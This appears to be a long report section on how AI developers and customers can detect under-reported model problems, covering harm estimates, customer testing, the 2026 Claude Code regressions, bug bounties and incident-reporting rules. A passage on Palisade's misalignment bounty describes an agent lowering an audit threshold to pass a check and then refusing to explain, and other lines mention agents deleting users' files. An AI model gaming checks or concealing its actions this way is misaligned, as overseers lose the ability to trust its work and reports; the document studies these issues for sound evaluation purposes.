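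The researchers built their main estimates from other sources. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all chatbots and estimated that the number of Americans using one each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate that 60 percent of responses were bad through July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

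| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", even though the total number of bad conversations grew.

That result is far from certain. The researchers made a rough judgment that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. A simulation with these ranges gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent. With the same ranges, the 2025 share of bad responses could be anywhere from about a fifth of the 2024 share to 1.7 times as high.

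The simulation also treats the harm and exposure figures as independent, although both came from the same estimates of user numbers. An error in those numbers would largely cancel out of the share. The fall from 60 to 33 percent therefore depends almost entirely on one company's tests, which used conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging. Ordinary conversations probably went better, so the estimate of 4 million is likely too high. The direction of the change is more credible, at least for ChatGPT.

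Annual totals also don't show how the number of bad conversations changed within 2025, a weakness Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. By the researchers' figures, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15 percent × 60 percent) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15 percent × 8 percent). The weekly number rose and then fell back between those dates.

Better records narrow the range considerably. American operators of driverless cars must report certain crashes, and the researchers counted 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage grew faster than the number of crashes, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and "mitigating" got a weight of 91 percent.

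### Rates per unit of use

The simplest correction is to divide recorded cases by the amount of use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, combines database entries, lawsuits and the safety disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic into an index of incidents. A second index tracks use through user numbers, messages, text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents rose to 3.8 times their starting level and use rose to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. With any one source left out, the estimated fall was between 69 and 89 percent.

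Dividing incidents by usage does not correct for changes in reporting. Trout and colleagues suspect that incidents increasingly go unreported as AI becomes routine. If cases had become five times less likely to be recorded, the ratio would have fallen just as far with no improvement in the models. Some of their data also measure enforcement against users, such as banned accounts, instead of model behavior. They found that the ratio of OpenAI's moderation actions to its message volume fell by only 12.5 percent between 2024 and 2025.

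Report rates can also be compared between groups of users. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) gives conditions on reporting behavior under which individual reports can reveal differences in true harm. Its method correctly identified the more affected groups in vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. When chatbot users who speak report a fault twice as often per conversation as those who type, the fault is twice as common in voice only if both groups are equally likely to report it.

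### Asking a random sample of users

A survey can reach people who never reported a problem. Kelley and colleagues matched their sample to the US population by age, gender, race, region and income, which a forum or feedback form cannot do. But respondents can describe only problems they noticed and blamed on the AI, so a survey recovers only problems lost after those first two stages.

Survey estimates of unreported problems depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites a survey in which 60 percent of Americans had used chatbots for information and advice, and 10 percent of users said that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them. That would be roughly 15 million people, compared with 9,001 incidents worldwide over more than ten years in the merged databases. Much of the gap may come from the word "harm", which could cover something as minor as a ruined dinner.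 A useful question describes one behavior and one period, such as whether a chatbot claimed in the past month to have done something it had not done. Even then, surveys can't measure rare problems well, because if 1 user in 1,000 has encountered a behavior, a survey of 1,500 users will find only one or two of them.

A survey can also measure the reporting rate directly by asking people whether they told anyone about a problem. No such figure appears to exist for chatbots. Google's programmers rated 0.6 percent of their coding assistant's replies, but that is a share of all replies, good and bad. The closest comparison is with fraud. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organization. Fraud victims usually discover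 their loss, so the reporting rate for a chatbot's flattery is probably lower.

### Grading conversations without looking at complaints

A developer can measure its own reporting rate by grading a random sample of conversations for a behavior. The graders should not know which users complained or which model version wrote the reply, because people who expect a fault are more likely to see one.

Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations a month, and graders find the behavior in 60 of 20,000 sampled conversations. That implies about 30,000 cases a month. If users reported 90 cases that month, about 1 case in 330 led to a report. Because the sample contains only 60 cases, the true figure could be between about 1 in 250 and 1 in 420 from sampling error alone.

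Grading can catch even problems that users enjoy, as Sharma and colleagues' ratings did, if graders recognize the behavior and the sample includes conversations where it happens. The resulting rate applies only to that behavior. Users who report broken code once in 50 cases may report flattery once in 100,000, so a team that multiplies all its complaint counts by the same factor will still rank the problems wrongly.

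### Estimating the unseen from an overlap

All of these corrections apply to a behavior somebody has already thought to look for. To estimate how many problems nobody has found, a team can compare lists of what two channels have found, using a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose users have reported 40 problems in a model. Auditors who have not seen those reports find 30, of which 12 are also on the users' list, so users had found 40 percent of the auditors' problems. If users found the same share of all the model's problems, the 40 they reported are 40 percent of the total, which is therefore 100. In general, the estimated total is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 12. The two lists contain 58 distinct problems (40 + 30 − 12),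 so an estimated 42 are still unfound.

The estimate is rough with such small numbers. *Context Engineering* (2026) uses the common Chapman correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. In this example it gives 97, with a 95 percent range of about 65 to 129. The correction also gives an answer when there is no overlap, but that answer can be meaningless. In *Context Engineering*, one reviewer had found no faults and another had found 12, and the formula gave a total of 12. This implies that the second reviewer missed nothing, but the first reviewer's result provides no evidence of that.

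The method assumes that both channels covered the same model over the same period, and that staff can tell when two reports describe the same problem. If staff fail to match four of the 12 shared problems, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

It also assumes that the channels work independently. Suppose the auditors read the users' forum and add ten problems from it to their own list. They now have 40 problems, of which 22 are also on the users' list, and the formula gives 40 × 40 / 22, or about 73. Together, the two lists still contain the same 58 problems, but the estimated number unseen has dropped from 42 to 15.

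Such copying is common, since journalists read Reddit and users read the news. Two incident databases that draw on the same newspapers are a particularly poor pair. A team can reduce the resulting error by recording where each finder first heard of a problem and leaving out of the second list any that came from the first.

Even without copying, an overlap can mislead because both channels tend to find the conspicuous problems. If 50 obvious problems each have a 70 percent chance of being on each list, and 50 obscure ones each have a 10 percent chance, each channel will find about 40, with about 25 in common. The formula then gives 64 when the true total is 100. Specialization can make the estimate too high. If users mostly notice tone and auditors mostly test for dangerous advice, they might find 40 and 30 problems with only two in common, and the estimate would be 600. Problems that neither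 channel could notice don't affect the figure. When two channels look for similar things, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

### Problems reported only once

A single channel can also provide an estimate if it keeps every report, including repeats. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) divides the number of problems reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 200 reports include ten problems that each came up once, the chance that the next report concerns a new problem is about 10/200, or 5 percent. The reasoning is that if many problems have been reported only once, others probably haven't been reported at all.

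Unlike the overlap estimate, this figure reflects how often people would run into the undiscovered problems. Forty problems that hardly anyone meets may matter less than one that many people meet. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the figure a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common faults and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent and the true value 7.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57 percent of the trials.

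The formula also needs a count of encounters, which automatic crash reports would provide. Complaints cover only what people chose to report, so a low estimate may mean that the same vocal users keep reporting the same faults. Many support desks merge duplicate reports into one entry, which makes every problem look as if it came up once and pushes the estimate to 100 percent. Staff should record the number of duplicates before merging them.

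## Using business customers' logs and tests

Ordinary users report only some of the problems they encounter, and the share varies by problem. A company that runs the same task through a model thousands of times a day can count the model's failures whether or not anyone complains.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to copy policy numbers from 10,000 letters a day, and a program checks each number against the insurer's records. If the model normally gets 1 letter in 100 wrong, the insurer expects about 100 errors a day, give or take about 10. A fault that doubles the error rate would produce about 200 errors the next day, far outside the usual range. A company that uses a model to give marriage advice could not run the same check, because nobody has a list of right answers.

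### What customers have and what limits them

The insurer has a log of every request and reply, a task that hardly changes, and a way to check the answers. It can usually also pin the model, which means requesting one dated version from the API and switching to a newer one only when it chooses. Pinning doesn't prevent changes to the servers that run the model, or to the harness if the insurer uses the developer's.

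Logs help only if something checks them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who warns that a person using Claude Code notices a drop in quality at once, while an automated pipeline can run three more tasks before anything looks wrong. Some failures are noticeable without a test, such as GPT-5.6's deletion of users' files, which Willison (2026) covered in July.

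Customers often can't share what they find. Their logs contain clients' letters or unpublished source code, and contracts may bar the developer from using them. In a Hacker News thread about Claude Code, one user said they could not share their session identifiers. Another recalled that Anthropic promises not to use enterprise customers' data, except when they send feedback. If that is right, the developer sees a business's bad session only when somebody there sends it.

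When a customer with its own harness gets worse results, the cause may also be a change the customer made, such as an edit to a prompt. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains says in LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) that without notice of changes, developers have to guess whether the fault is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it.

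### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Thousands of programmers had to make that guess about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes, all in the harness.

In February, Anthropic set the default effort for its new Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code to "high". Effort controls how long the model reasons before it acts, and at high effort it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had done slightly worse in its tests but was much faster. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 Anthropic raised it.

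The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. The bug caused the program to delete reasoning again on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had done things, and users called it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster. It fixed the bug on April 10.

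On April 16, alongside Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problems. The company later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

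Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March but published its account only on April 23, 50 days after the first change. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own use and tests didn't reproduce the problems. Many employees were running a different build than the public. Two unrelated experiments also hid the reasoning bug, one of them even when staff tested the public build. Finding the cause of that bug took more than a week.

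Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read its account, and estimated that he prompted more in such sessions than in new ones. Although he is one unusually heavy user, Anthropic's tests evidently gave too little weight to a situation some customers are in all day.

In this case, the problem was recognized quickly but took a long time to diagnose. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the meantime, Anthropic's initial statements implied that users were largely to blame.

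### What the AMD analysis got right and wrong

One group of customers had measured the decline. On April 2 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page, where programmers report faults. *Thinking Depth Regression* (Agent Hypervisor, 2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. The original analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects. Vanik had Claude write it from his records.

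| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are good because they come from ordinary logs, don't require judging the code's quality, and describe a specific habit, editing before reading. Anthropic later confirmed that something had gone wrong in March.

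The analysis blamed shallower reasoning, and that was at least partly right, since two of Anthropic's three changes shortened or erased the model's reasoning. Vanik estimated that the reasoning had already shrunk by about 67 percent by late February. The analysis also matched the drop in quality to the weeks when Anthropic began hiding the reasoning from users, a change phased in between March 5 and 12, but this match was less convincing. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, and that anyone analyzing saved transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. Vanik's weekly figures also show that the decline began earlier, with file reads per edit falling from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16.

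InfoQ found that the symptoms closely matched the three causes in Anthropic's account, but the earliest of those causes dates from March 4, after most of the fall in reading. Cherny's reply pointed to an earlier possible cause, the arrival of Opus 4.6 on February 9 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. A few hours later, he reported that in five sessions submitted by a user, Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, although the effort setting was high throughout. The user switched adaptive thinking off at his suggestion but still got poor results. The February decline may therefore have come partly from the new model, but Anthropic's April account does not settle the question.

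It may also have come partly from the customer. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Based on the percentages in the table, there were only about 1,160 edits in the good period and nearly 15,000 in the bad one, so the baseline could reflect a few unusually careful tasks.

Two of the most striking figures are even weaker evidence. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik had built its list of phrases from incidents during the decline. He also reported an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, but his February figures show 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests. Every prompt needs at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

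### The server faults of 2025

Anthropic had dealt with a similar set of overlapping faults in its servers the previous summer. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a routing bug at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. It grew after an unrelated change on August 29 in how the company balanced its traffic, and peaked at 16 percent. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to a wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server would probably have the next ones go there too, while other users could notice nothing.

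The other two bugs added to the confusion. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word, depending on unrelated factors such as whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

| Fault | Where | Start | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | Servers | Aug 5, 2025 | Sept 4 | 30 |
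| Stray characters | Servers | Aug 25, 2025 | Sept 2 | 8 |
| Likely words dropped (Haiku 3.5) | Servers | Aug 25, 2025 | Sept 4 | 10 |
| Lower default effort | Harness | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7 | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | Harness | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10 | 15 |
| Limit on length | Harness | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20 | 4 |

Anthropic's tests missed the server faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final score hardly changes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading problem conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody connected the two. A shared calendar listing every system change alongside daily complaint counts might have shown the link.

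### Building a test set

A customer who wants to detect such faults needs to run a fixed test set before anything goes wrong, because the customer can't go back and test the developer's servers as they were. A few hundred real tasks with known answers are a good start. Removing confidential details when building the set lets the customer send a failing task to the developer later.

The tasks should cover the ways people work. A set of only short, new sessions could not have revealed the reasoning bug, so some tests should resume a session after more than an hour's break. Customers should record the model version, harness version, settings, cloud service and time with each result. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 between April 10 and April 20, so "mid-April" would not identify the version tested. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the changes by version and date. Customers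 should also choose important settings themselves, since anyone who had set the effort to high would have avoided the March 4 change.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Because models' answers are partly random, one run of the test set can mislead. Suppose a version succeeds on 70 percent of runs and the customer wants to detect a fall to 67 percent. Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, which is called the test's power.

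With *n* runs of each version, the random error in the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / *n*) = √(0.4311 / *n*)

To meet the standard, the real difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference, with 1.96 needed to pass the false-alarm threshold and another 0.84 to pass it 80 percent of the time. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.8 × √(0.4311 / *n*) gives about 3,750 runs per version. At an assumed $2 a run, comparing the two versions would cost $15,000.

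| Success rate falls from 70% to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 69% | 33,000 |
| 67% | 3,750 |
| 65% | 1,400 |
| 60% | 350 |
| 50% | 90 |

Many tests are far too small to detect the changes people look for. One public tracker ran 50 programming tasks through Claude Code each day, and a commenter noted that its threshold for a significant daily change was 14 points. In the same discussion, a co-author of the SWE-bench programming benchmark advised running 300 tasks five to ten times a day. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs would be enough to detect a drop of roughly three to five points between one day and another.

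The formula assumes the worst case, in which every task is equally uncertain. In a fixed test set, many tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. Suppose that of 300 tasks, 180 always succeed, 60 always fail and 60 succeed half the time. The overall rate is still 70 percent, but all the randomness comes from the last 60. If the new version is about equally variable, comparing the versions task by task takes about 870 runs per version, or roughly three per task. The result applies only to those 300 tasks. An occasional failure on a task that has succeeded a hundred times is also worth investigating by itself.

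According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. If that meant a fall in success rate from 70 to 37 percent, about 30 runs per version would be enough to detect it, but Nolan does not explain how the team calculated the figure. Nolan also cites tests by the firm Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52 percent of tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51 percent and Sonnet 4.5 in 50 percent. These tests compare different models and show almost no difference between them, so they are not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March.

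Customers who test every day will also get false alarms. With a 5 percent significance threshold, about one in 20 comparisons will show a difference even when nothing has changed, so they should confirm any drop with a second batch of runs before reporting it.

### Finding which part changed

Once a drop is confirmed, the customer can locate it by changing one thing at a time.

| Change only | A drop suggests a fault in |
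|---|---|
| The date, with the same pinned model and the customer's own harness | The servers |
| The cloud service that runs the model | One service's servers |
| The version of the harness | The harness |
| The version of the model | The model |

The faults in 2026 did not affect the API, so a company using it through its own harness would have seen no decline. They did affect companies that had built products on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a ready-made harness for programmers.

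The length limit shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. It came out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a customer who adopted both at once could easily have blamed the new model. Running the old model, Opus 4.6, in the new harness would have shown that it had got worse too.

The server faults of 2025 were harder to separate this way. At the peak, Amazon's cloud service misrouted only 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, so comparing it with Anthropic's own API was the right test. If a wrong server cut the success rate from 70 to 50 percent and 16 percent of requests were affected, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points, and a customer would need about 3,300 runs on each service to detect the drop. With 0.8 percent affected, the rate would fall by 0.16 points, and the customer would need about 1.3 million runs on each. Counting a specific symptom is much easier. A short program can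 search English replies for Thai characters, and if there are normally none, a handful is enough to raise suspicion.

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found several small causes, described in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made replies switch languages had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Customers were also connecting more outside tools and running more sessions that were so long that Codex had to summarize and restart them, which lowered quality. A customer whose own projects have grown can check whether the model has declined by rerunning tasks from several months earlier.

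### A report the developer can reproduce

Anthropic said it solved the 2026 case because users sent sessions through its feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. OpenAI improved Codex's feedback command during its own investigation so that staff could trace a bad session to the exact hardware that ran it.

A useful report gives the request or session identifier, the versions and settings, the time, and the results of repeated attempts. An engineer who knows that a test failed 14 of 40 runs on this version and 3 of 40 on the last one can estimate how many attempts it will take to see the fault, and can check whether a fix has worked. Customers should also rerun the test after the fix. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found the length limit still in Claude Code's instructions after Anthropic announced its removal.

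A good report can speed up the repair even when the problem is found late. In October 2025, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a fault in a security measure that ran as the program started. The account of OpenAI's October investigation, published 30 days after the release, did not mention the fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release, and included steps to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect. The fix is dated January 9.

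## Running bug bounties and handling formal flaw reports

A bug bounty can get skilled people to test model behaviors that customers and users would find only by accident, and the developer's rules determine which ones they test. Google has paid outsiders for reporting security flaws since 2010, but AI developers have been slower to pay for reports of what a model does on its own.

### How the rules direct the search

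Bounty hunters look mostly for the kinds of flaws that earn rewards. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, it asked researchers to report problems with the model's own behavior through a separate form. It said such problems took too much specialist research to investigate, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. By March 2026, the program had paid for 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

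The size of the reward affects how much effort a kind of flaw attracts. A critical security flaw in ChatGPT or Codex now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety problems, in March 2026. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found later that year that the new program had paid for six reports and that its recent average payment was $250, the minimum. A researcher who can find both kinds of flaw will probably look for security flaws.

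Developers can also direct researchers' effort toward new products, whose problems are not yet known. OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features. By contrast, Anthropic's rules treat products in preview or beta as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably lowers the reward. Google invites selected researchers to live events. Its first AI event, in Tokyo in April 2025, brought in more than 70 reports and cost over $400,000, or about $5,700 a report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

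The proof a developer requires determines which reports it accepts. Anthropic pays only if its staff can reproduce the flaw from the report. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only once for several flaws with the same cause. These rules save money, but they give later finders no financial reason to report the flaw, and the number of people who independently find a flaw is useful evidence of how common it is.

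Someone then has to sort the reports. In the first days of OpenAI's 2023 program, staff accepted or rejected a report within two hours on average, according to Fortune (2023). Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. Neither figure includes the time needed to fix a flaw. Sorting has become harder because AI tools can write plausible reports of flaws that don't exist, and Anthropic reserves the right to close such reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a program for widely used software, temporarily stopped accepting reports in 2026 because of a flood of AI-assisted submissions, SecurityWeek reported.

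Most programs also ask for secrecy. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, though they are free to report similar flaws to other companies. Secrecy protects users from attackers while engineers fix the flaw. But a model that flatters people gives attackers little to exploit, so keeping that problem secret mainly prevents users from recognizing it in their own chats. Secrecy also keeps the bounty's findings out of the public lists that outsiders compare to estimate how many problems remain unfound.

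### Whether misbehavior without an attacker counts

Bounties come from computer security, where a flaw matters because someone could exploit it. Many behavioral problems involve no attacker. The main programs treat them differently:

| Program | What it pays for | Unwanted behavior without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account restrictions | Yes, if an agent's action could plausibly cause material harm |
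| Anthropic's bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No, but a separate email address takes reports |
| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak information or steal a model | No, but users can report it inside the product |
| Private contests at OpenAI and Anthropic | Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to answer what its maker trained it to refuse | No |

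OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to paying for reports of behavioral problems. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, it covers agents that act without the user's proper understanding or confirmation, or that mislead the user. Someone who reported an agent for deleting a customer's files unprompted could therefore earn a reward. OpenAI (2026) excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that make the model use rude language. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the report identifies a discrete fix. Flattery would probably not qualify, because the usual remedy is to retrain the model, and an outsider cannot know which part of the training to change.

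Google began excluding hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, from its bug bounty in 2023 (Google, 2023). Its dedicated AI program, launched in October 2025, also excludes "alignment issues". Google's reason is that a reward program is the wrong format for content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google encourages people to report them through the product instead, with details of the model and the context. It doesn't pay for these reports, so they depend on users' goodwill, like other feedback.

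Microsoft has an AI bounty too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such programs and found that many concentrate on security and leave out bias, unfairness and misinformation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Harmful output was in scope at 45 percent and hallucination at 17 percent. Those two shares must refer only to companies that take a position on the subject, since so few mention AI at all. Most of the public incidents involving these companies concerned harmful or false content, while the policies focused on technical flaws.

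### Paying for findings about behavior

The idea of paying people to find behavioral problems predates ChatGPT. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety, because outsiders had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. In 2021, Twitter offered rewards for evidence of bias in its image-cropping program. Few companies followed. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found five programs in all and identified the main difficulty as defining bias precisely enough to judge reports without excluding biases nobody has thought of. Companies also have a reason not to start a bounty, because it may show that they need to rebuild their model.

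Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, ran a bounty for examples of misbehaving agents in August and September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Each entrant sent a prompt, an explanation and a small self-contained computer environment. Palisade ran an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment, a language model checked the log for misbehavior, and then people reviewed every example. The misbehavior had to arise without a contrived prompt, and the judges also wanted a clear threat, a new kind of case and a story likely to spread.

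Of 295 submissions, nine won prizes of $250 to $1,000, totaling $3,750. In one winning case, the agent had to run a financial audit and get it past an automatic check. The check required some suspicious transactions, but the audit reported none, so the agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000. It also found and fixed a real fault in the audit program, but it never restored the original threshold. When asked how it had done the task, it refused to explain.

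A case like this is good evidence that the behavior can happen, and anyone can rerun it. But Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could revise a scenario until the agent misbehaved, so it is poor evidence of how often the behavior happens. They also did not test other wordings of the prompts. The judging criteria deliberately exclude many problems, such as mild habits that everyone has already noticed, because these are neither new nor alarming.

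### Which problems a bounty can find

Bounties work best when anyone can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of a fixed set of safety questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered the same sum for jailbreaks that worked across many topics. The companies had already decided that the behavior was bad, so the judges did not have to.

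Bounties also suit problems with rare triggers, because deliberate search can find those triggers much sooner than ordinary use. Once a tester has found the trigger, the developer can reproduce the problem.

Problems that appear in only some replies to a common request fare much worse. For hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the behavior to occur in at least half of attempts. For other problems, the Effective Altruism Forum essay reports, researchers must show that the result is consistent or, if it is only occasional, that it has a high impact and is not a fluke. Consider two invented faults in a product with 100 million conversations a day:

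| | Rare trigger | Rare reply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with the trigger | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a bad reply each time | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cases a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Meets a 50 percent rule | Yes | No |

The fault that affects 100 times as many people fails the rule. A bounty for behavioral faults could instead accept a measured rate, such as 20 bad replies in 20,000 attempts with the same prompt. The developer could check the claim with about 3,000 automatic runs, which would have a 95 percent chance of showing the fault at least once if the reported rate is right.

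Mild habits are harder still, because no single reply proves them. To show that a model flatters people too much, a researcher needs many conversations, a grader and an agreed standard for "too much". Bounties are also poorly suited to harms that develop slowly, because a tester who is paid per finding has little reason to use a product every day for months. Developers have to look for these problems in other ways, including through independent auditors, who test without payment from the developer.

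### FLARE-AI and the standard report

A person who finds a problem outside a bounty's scope often doesn't know where to send it. Longpre and colleagues identify three faults in the existing reporting channels. They are hard to find, even for experienced researchers, partly because one developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Their forms are incompatible, asking for different facts and using different categories. And recipients don't usually forward reports to other developers, so a researcher who finds the same flaw in five companies' models has to write to all five.

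The group compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not for details such as the version or whether the person was using the website, the API or another company's product. Without those details, a developer may be unable to tell whether a fault is in the model or in the software around it.

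FLARE-AI, which the group presented in 2026, is a free form for reporting any kind of flaw in any company's system. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow.

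The shortest report has six required fields:

- who is reporting, which can be left anonymous
- which system is affected
- what kind of flaw it is
- a description
- what it affects
- when it happened

A fuller report has up to 30 fields, including the steps to reproduce the flaw, a session identifier so the developer can find the session in its logs, test statistics, supporting files and whether the flaw is already public. Reporters state separately how severe the flaw is for one person and for society. Researchers who tried early versions of the form had pointed out that sycophancy may look trivial in one conversation but be serious across millions.

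When someone reporting a flaw names the model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to its developer and any relevant security agencies and incident databases. The person can also choose from dozens of other organizations. The program then sends the same report to every recipient, by email or directly to their systems. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can convert it to their own categories. FLARE-AI does not store the report, and people can download it and send it themselves.

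The main evidence that FLARE-AI works comes from sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The researchers identified confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. If it succeeds, it should mainly help people who have recognized a problem and want to report it, and it should shorten the delay for other developers whose models have the same flaw. It cannot help when users don't notice a problem.

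### Legal deadlines

Once a developer knows of a sufficiently serious incident, the law may require it to report within days.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as some hiring software | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that make the most capable general models | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
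| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours |

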